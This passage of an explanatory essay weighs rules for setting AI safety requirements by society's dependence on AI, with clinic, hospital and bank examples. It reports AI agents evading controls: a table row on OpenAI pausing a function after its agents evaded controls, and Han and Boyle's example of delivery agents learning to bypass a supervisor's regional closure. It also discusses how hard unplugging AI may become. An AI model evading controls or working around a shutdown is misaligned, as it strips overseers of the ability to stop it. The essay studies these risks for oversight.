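| OpenAI and Anthropic safety frameworks | Mainly the model | The company, according to the model's abilities and, for Anthropic, its lead over competitors | No such duty reported |
| Retirement notices | Model | The company, when it decides to retire a model | No, though OpenAI recommends replacements |
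| Anthropic's weight preservation | Model | Anthropic, which keeps the weights after retirement | No |
| OpenAI's September pause | One function of its most capable models | OpenAI, after its agents evaded controls | No such duty reported |

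## Which level of dependence should set the safety requirement?

Before a developer sells a new AI model to hospitals, a regulator has to decide how much evidence of safety to demand. Fairly thin evidence may be enough if the hospitals could simply switch to another model, but not if a fault could cost them every AI that does the job. There are four plausible rules for setting the requirement:

| Rule | What the regulator considers | What this might mean for the clinic's letter writer |
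|---|---|---|
| Model rule | How one model behaves | The developer tests that model before release |
| Class rule | How much people depend on all the models that do the task | Clinics may adopt AI widely only if they could still send their letters without it |
| Use rule | What people use the model for | Letters about test results need more evidence than appointment reminders |
| Shared-fault rule | The largest group of systems that one fault could force out together | A model needs more evidence if most clinics use models that could fail with it |

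None of these rules is enough alone. The shared-fault rule is the best guide to how much people could lose, but nobody can yet measure shared faults well. The class rule deals with the most serious danger, but it's hard to say who would have to obey it.

### Testing one model at a time

The best argument for a model rule is that someone can carry it out. A developer can test its own model, change the training and postpone the release, while nobody can do this for a whole capability class. The developer can also pay for the harm its model causes. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that the law should treat developing the most advanced AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. People who do such things are strictly liable, meaning they pay for any harm even if they took reasonable care.

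A model rule also suits dangers that don't depend on how many people use a model. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, one user is enough to create the danger, however many clinics use it to write letters.

The main objection is that tests of a model can't show how hard it would be to withdraw. Sourbut's essay *Can't we just unplug it?*, also published as *Un-unpluggability*, describes this difficulty as a property of a system in relation to its surroundings. The same model could be easy to withdraw this year and very hard to withdraw in five years, without any change to its weights. A regulator who demanded evidence in proportion to the loss from withdrawing each model would demand less as more models came out, because each would be easier to replace, even though clinics might be losing the ability to work without any of them.

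### Why a late discovery can be too late

The argument for a class rule goes back to David Collingridge, a British historian of science. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes the dilemma he set out in 1980. While a technology is new, society can still control it but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow".

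Suppose the clinic's letters were worth 80 a month before it had AI. With AI they seem to be worth 100, but a hidden fault does 25 of damage, so their real value is 75. If the clinic discovers the fault in the first month, it goes back to unaided work and gets 80. If it discovers the fault five years later, after the typists have left, unaided work is worth only 60. The clinic then keeps the faulty AI and gets 75, which is better than 60 but less than it got before it had AI.

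With these numbers, the date of discovery matters for any fault that does between 20 and 40 of damage. The clinic would tolerate a smaller fault even at the start, and would give up AI over a larger one even after five years. A clinic that discovers a fault in this range late is stuck with it only if every model has it, which is why supporters of a class rule want strong evidence before AI is widely adopted.

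People may also resist a withdrawal that would be good for society as a whole. Officials at the British Foreign Office asked Sourbut whether we could just unplug AI if it became too dangerous. Sourbut compared AI to organisations that are "too big to fail", whose removal would damage other things that people value. Everyone who would suffer that damage has a reason to oppose the removal, so it isn't clear who the "we" in the officials' question is. At the clinic, a patient who received a wrong dose may want the software gone, while the manager who would have to hire typists wants to keep it. Sourbut expected emotional dependence to create perhaps as much resistance as economic dependence, and the campaign to keep GPT-4o is some evidence for this.

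*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI. One is society's dependence on AI combined with public support for it, which Barnett rates "difficult" to reverse, one step below "almost impossible". As AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life, the immediate drawbacks of restraint become easier to see. According to Barnett, dependence and the political influence of AI companies also worsen each other's effects. He warns that governments may recognise a point of no return only after they have passed it, so he wants them to act early.

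These ratings are Barnett's judgements, not measurements. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development. His argument is also about restraining future development, which is easier than taking away AI people already use.

### Who would have to obey a class rule?

A new model usually adds almost nothing to dependence on its class. In the earlier example, a fourth model didn't change what the clinic would lose without any AI. The fourth and fifth developers can therefore each say, truthfully, that blocking its own model would protect nobody. The first developer can say that no clinic depended on AI when its model came out. But together the developers created the dependence by making the typists unnecessary.

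If a regulator applied the safety requirement only to newcomers, it would also protect the companies already in the market. Clinics would have fewer models to choose from without becoming less dependent on AI.

Car exhaust poses the same problem. One more car makes no noticeable difference to a city's air, but governments still apply exhaust limits to every car. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts that societies put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started cleaning them up. It counts such late corrections as successes only if nature is resilient enough not to collapse in the meantime. With AI, the risk is that people's ability to work unaided will not recover in time.

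So the small contribution of each model isn't a reason to reject the class rule, but the regulator has to place the duty somewhere else. It could share the duty among all the developers. If joint tests of letter-writing AI cost 12 million a year, for example, a company with a quarter of the market would pay 3 million. That would fund the tests, but if they revealed a fault in every model, someone would still need the power to make all the companies act. Also, a developer that had published its weights and gone bankrupt couldn't pay or fix anything.

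A second possibility is to limit how much each sector depends on AI, which would bind the users. The limit might require hospitals to have radiologists read a fifth of all scans without AI. If 100 hospitals each keep enough staff in practice, all 100 can stop using AI on the same day, whereas 100 plans to switch supplier may all fail together. The limit would have to apply to every hospital, or those that paid for extra radiologists would be at a disadvantage. Setting it would also be partly a guess, because nobody knows how much practice is needed to preserve a skill.

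The regulator could instead wait until total use reaches a trigger, then demand stronger evidence from every supplier, including those already in the market. The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for rebuilding the fallback:

trigger = level of use at which the fallback fails − growth in use per year × years needed to rebuild

Suppose hospitals could no longer manage without AI once it read 70% of their scans. If use grew by 10 percentage points a year and training enough radiologists took three years, the trigger for stricter rules would be 40%. But nobody knows the real threshold, and if Barnett is right that such thresholds are invisible in advance, a careful regulator would set the trigger well below 40%. Companies might also rush to sign up hospitals before the stricter rules began, and someone would have to count total use, which no current rule requires.

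Sector limits look the most workable of these options. A hospital knows which of its staff can read a scan, and a limit protects the fallback directly, whatever happens in the market for models. Joint tests could still help find faults that no single hospital would notice.

### Electricity and the cost of waiting

Critics of a class rule can point out that society depends on electricity far more than on AI. Nobody made the first power companies prove that hospitals could manage without them. Governments responded to this dependence with reliability standards and backup generators, and they could do the same for AI.

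The history gives this objection considerable support. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a partial reply to Collingridge, treats electricity grids, civil aviation and nuclear power as risks that society has managed well. Engineers built several layers of protection into these systems, and competent organisations run them. By the article's account, nuclear power has had a far better safety record than people feared, although Collingridge saw it as the clearest case of his dilemma. Dependence alone is therefore a poor reason to refuse a technology.

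AI differs from electricity in two ways. A power cut is obvious, but a model that reads scans can keep running and give wrong answers for months, and a standard that only kept it running would not prevent this. A second AI model may also share the first one's faults, whereas a hospital's generator doesn't usually share the grid's. According to the same article, risks are harder to manage when a technology's capabilities are diffuse and weakly defined, which seems to fit a model that can read scans, write letters and keep someone company.

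Society's dependence on electricity was also partly a choice. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the "hedging circle", in which planners increased the supply of energy in case demand grew, consumers responded by using more, and the growth seemed to prove the planners right. A hospital could do something similar if it bought enough AI to read twice as many scans, ordered more scans because it could, and then found it had far too few radiologists to read them without AI.

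A stronger objection is that waiting also leads to deaths. Suppose AI would save 100 patients a year by spotting urgent cases sooner, and a class rule delays it by two years for testing. 200 patients would die because of the delay. Suppose also a 10% chance of a shared fault that would kill 3,000 people before hospitals could stop using AI. If the tests would catch the fault half the time, they would prevent 0.1 × 0.5 × 3,000 = 150 deaths on average, fewer than the delay causes. If they would catch it 80% of the time, they would prevent 240, and the delay would be worthwhile. A regulator who can't say what the extra tests would find therefore has a weak case for waiting.

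The older method may also be dangerous. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites an estimate that coal-fired power stations caused 13,200 deaths in the United States in 2010. That is more than three times the article's projected death toll from the Chernobyl nuclear disaster over many years. A country that rejected nuclear power for safety and burned coal instead may well have made the more dangerous choice. Likewise, a regulator has to compare AI triage with triage by tired nurses on a night shift, not with perfect triage.

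There are also options between waiting and adopting AI everywhere. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge didn't think his dilemma was insurmountable. According to Genus and Stirling, he wanted society to keep several technical options open, prefer decisions that are easy to correct, and rely on many small units instead of a few large ones. For example, ten hospitals could use AI for two years while 90 others worked without it. Patients in the ten would get the benefits early, and the hospitals would find common faults while staff could still work unaided.

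The ten hospitals would probably miss a rare fault. If it harmed one patient in 100,000 and the hospitals together saw 50,000 patients a year, they would expect one case in two years. Genus and Stirling also criticise Collingridge for not explaining how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how to give those people influence. A trial run by hospital managers could easily measure the hours saved and overlook what patients thought of the result.

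### Judging each use separately

A use rule starts from the fact that mistakes do more harm in some uses than in others. If an AI system sends a patient with a heart attack to the back of the queue, the patient may die within hours, whereas a chat companion that forgets the name of someone's cat does little harm. Hospital regulators already know what safe treatment looks like and who could provide it without AI. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues more broadly that AI, unlike space travel or early cyberspace, mostly changes activities that traditional jurisdictions already cover. On this view, medical regulators can oversee medical AI, and bank supervisors AI in banks.

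The main objection is that a hospital, or the vendor that supplies it, often can't repair a model that another company trained. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* examines this mathematically. A general-purpose developer first decides how much to invest in a model's safety and performance, then specialists adapt the model to particular uses and share the revenue with the developer. The paper finds that weak safety rules aimed mainly at the specialists can backfire. A plausible reason is that the developer spends less on safety when it expects the law to make the specialists do more. A use rule would therefore work better alongside a duty on the developer.

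Uses are also hard to determine. Someone who subscribes to a chatbot for office work may start talking to it at night about a divorce, though no regulator has approved it as a companion. Regulators who each review one sector can also miss a weakness that several sectors share. A hospital, an ambulance service and a care home might all pass their reviews by promising to hire temporary nurses from the same agency.

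### Judging by the largest shared fault

A shared-fault rule avoids this blind spot because the regulator looks for whatever could make many systems fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that failures may become correlated if essential institutions share models or infrastructure. They also note that handing work to AI does not by itself mean losing control, since people may still have replacements and the power to change the arrangement. A shared fault is dangerous largely because it leaves people without those replacements.

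Suppose 100 hospitals use four models, with 25 hospitals on each. If one model fails, its 25 hospitals switch to another model and lose 4 each, or 100 in total. If all four fail together, each of the 100 hospitals loses 40, or 4,000 in total.

But suppose that one of the four works differently, does not have the fault and has room for all 75 hospitals that need to switch. It is a weaker model, so each of them loses 10, for a total of 750 instead of 4,000. A regulator could reasonably require less evidence in a market that includes such a model than in one with ten near copies. This also helps with the problem of the newcomer that adds nothing to dependence, because a newcomer that fails differently could greatly help hospitals that have never used it, while a near copy would add little to the fallback.

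It is hard to tell which models belong in the same group. Models from different companies often give the same wrong answers, but researchers disagree about how much of this is because the questions are hard, and tests can only cover faults that someone thought to look for. The group also depends on the cause. A court order might stop every model from one country, while an error in a popular set of training data would affect the models that learned from it, wherever their developers were. A very cautious regulator might treat all large neural networks as a single group. The rule would then apply to the whole paradigm, making it even harder to say who should carry out the duty.

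### Making withdrawal less drastic

Regulators could also reduce what people lose in a withdrawal, so that choosing the wrong rule would do less harm. A provider could keep an older, weaker model ready for each important use, with prompts already adapted and tested. If the new model proved dangerous, the provider could move its customers to the old one within minutes. If the newer models' letters are worth 100 to the clinic, the older model's 85, and unaided work 60, the clinic would lose 15 instead of 40 when the newer models were withdrawn.

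Switching to an older or weaker model can help with a shared fault, depending on where the fault came from. If the danger is an ability that only the newest models have, such as breaking into computer systems, a weaker model may be safe because it can't do as much. If a recent update caused the fault, an earlier version should be free of it. But if the old and new models learned the same mistake from the same text, switching between them won't remove it. The clinic then needs a fallback that doesn't rely on the same kind of AI, such as templates and typists.

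Suppose the older model shares the fault in 30% of withdrawals. The clinic's average loss is then 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 40 = 22.5, still much less than 40. However, a clinic with a good fallback model may see less reason to keep its staff in practice. If the value of their unaided work falls to 40, the loss when the fault is shared rises from 40 to 60, and the average loss rises to 28.5. A fallback model therefore reduces the loss from most withdrawals but could increase the loss from the worst one.

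Rehearsals would help prevent that. A hospital could switch off its AI for 72 hours and record how long staff took to get the work under control, how many mistakes they made, and which of them had never done the job without AI. It would decide in advance what should trigger a real shutdown and who could order one. When the AI came back, it would at first only advise staff, who would still make the decisions. A hospital that has never rehearsed this may have a written fallback plan that its staff can't carry out.

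A three-day rehearsal without AI can understate how much a hospital depends on it. If a hospital receives 300 scans a day and its radiologists can read 280 without AI, the backlog after three days is 60, which they can clear with some overtime. After 30 days, it is 600. A hospital that rehearses alone can also borrow staff from its neighbours, which it couldn't do if they had all lost AI. Regional exercises would be more realistic but riskier for patients, so simulations would be a sensible first step.

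A third approach is to design AI systems so that people can switch off one function and keep the rest. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, propose this for groups of cooperating AI agents. In their example, some agents plan delivery routes, and others check the routes, send out the vehicles and repair communication links. A supervisor can close a region by withholding routes into it. But over time, the checking agents learn to keep old routes and the repair agents learn to restore broken links. Vehicles then keep entering the closed region, even though the supervisor still withholds new routes and every agent acts within its role. A gate that requires a current permit for each dispatch would stop them.

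Han and Boyle count a restriction as usable only if it keeps the risk below a set ceiling and useful service above a set floor. Suppose the ceiling is a 1% chance that a vehicle enters the closed region, and the floor is 80% of normal deliveries elsewhere. With invented figures, the supervisor's options might look like this after the agents have learned:

| Restriction | Risk | Deliveries elsewhere | Usable? |
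|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold new routes | 30% | 95% | No, the risk is too high |
| Require a current permit | 0.5% | 90% | Yes |
| Shut everything down | 0% | 0% | No, there is no service |

A total shutdown meets any upper limit on risk, but it fails any requirement to maintain some level of service. A hospital is in this position if it can switch off its AI but has nobody to read the scans.

Han and Boyle also suggest separating the right to restrict a system from the right to restore it, because stopping needs less evidence than restarting. For example, a senior nurse could immediately stop a model from suggesting drug doses, but restoring that function would require independent approval. These are proposals for research, and they present no test results. They concede that the permit gate is easy to add once someone knows about the bypass, and that the hard part is knowing about it in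 advance. The approach also works only for faults confined to a particular function. Flattery can appear in any conversation, so there is no separate function to switch off.

### Halting new models while keeping old ones

Dependence on existing AI is a much weaker argument against halting the development of new models than against withdrawing the old ones. Under the plan Barnett describes, governments would ban training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing and would monitor large clusters of AI chips. People could keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous. The clinic would keep its letter writer and miss only future improvements. Barnett prefers this arrangement partly because it would reduce the material and political burden of restraint.

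It is also easier to enforce a limit on training a dangerous model than a limit on running it. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor very small clusters as well. Even if the model were deleted, nobody yet has a reliable way to prove to a rival country that no copies remain.

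A halt would still face opposition. Companies have invested in data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and people who like their AI companion may be looking forward to a better one. A halt could also turn into a withdrawal. If countries didn't trust each other's monitoring, Barnett writes, they might switch off their AI chips as a last resort and let inspectors check. The clinic would then lose its existing model too.

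Halting work on larger models does not fix faults in the models that people already use. If every current model misreads the same kind of scan, banning larger models will not stop hospitals from getting those scans wrong. A regulator therefore has to decide both how much evidence to require before a developer trains or releases a more capable model and how much to require before an existing model spreads to more hospitals. Dependence matters most for the second decision, although the first becomes politically harder as more people rely on AI.

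### Three uses compared

The four rules give different results for a companion chatbot, a bank's coding assistant and a system that helps a hospital with triage, which means deciding which patients to see first. The ratings below are judgements about how much evidence each rule would demand:

| Rule | Companion chatbot | Bank's coding assistant | Hospital triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rule | Strict, because users may bond with one model | Light, because programmers can switch | Strict |
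| Class rule | Uncertain, because nobody knows what users would do without any chatbot | Strict if new programmers can't code unaided | Strict if nurses stop doing triage |
| Use rule | Light for entertainment, strict for people in crisis | Strict for payment software, lighter for internal tools | Strict |
| Shared-fault rule | Strict, because flattery is common to many models | Strict if assistants make the same security mistakes | Strict if models miss the same patients |

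The use rule and the shared-fault rule disagree most about the companion. Under the use rule, a regulator who sees it as entertainment may ask for very little. The shared-fault rule would require evidence about flattery before millions of people become attached, because another chatbot might have the same fault. The provider can't easily settle the matter by declaring a purpose, since the same person may use the chatbot for jokes one day and for help in a crisis a few days later. Testing how every widely used companion handles a crisis seems justified even under a lenient use rule, because it would delay the product much less than proving that users could live without it.

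The model rule and the class rule differ most for the coding assistant. The bank can replace one assistant with another fairly easily, so a regulator who looked only at single models would see little to worry about. But over several years, the bank could end up with programmers who can't maintain its software without AI.

Withdrawing AI systems also doesn't remove a shared fault from work they have already produced. If several assistants had written the same security hole into the software of many banks, the hole would remain after the banks stopped using the assistants. Programmers would have to find and repair it, possibly without AI. For this use, it would therefore be sensible to require independent checks of the code and a record of which parts AI wrote, as well as tests of the assistant.

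For hospital triage, all four rules point towards strict requirements but different duties. Under a model rule, the developer tests its system on past patients' records. Under a use rule, the hospital also tries it on its own patients, with nurses able to overrule it. A class rule would require enough nurses who can do triage unaided, and a shared-fault rule would require a second method that fails differently, such as a paper scoring chart. A hospital may not be able to afford all of this at once. After the basic tests, keeping nurses in practice is probably the best use of its money, because they can take over whether the fault is in one model or all of them, even before anyone has identified it.
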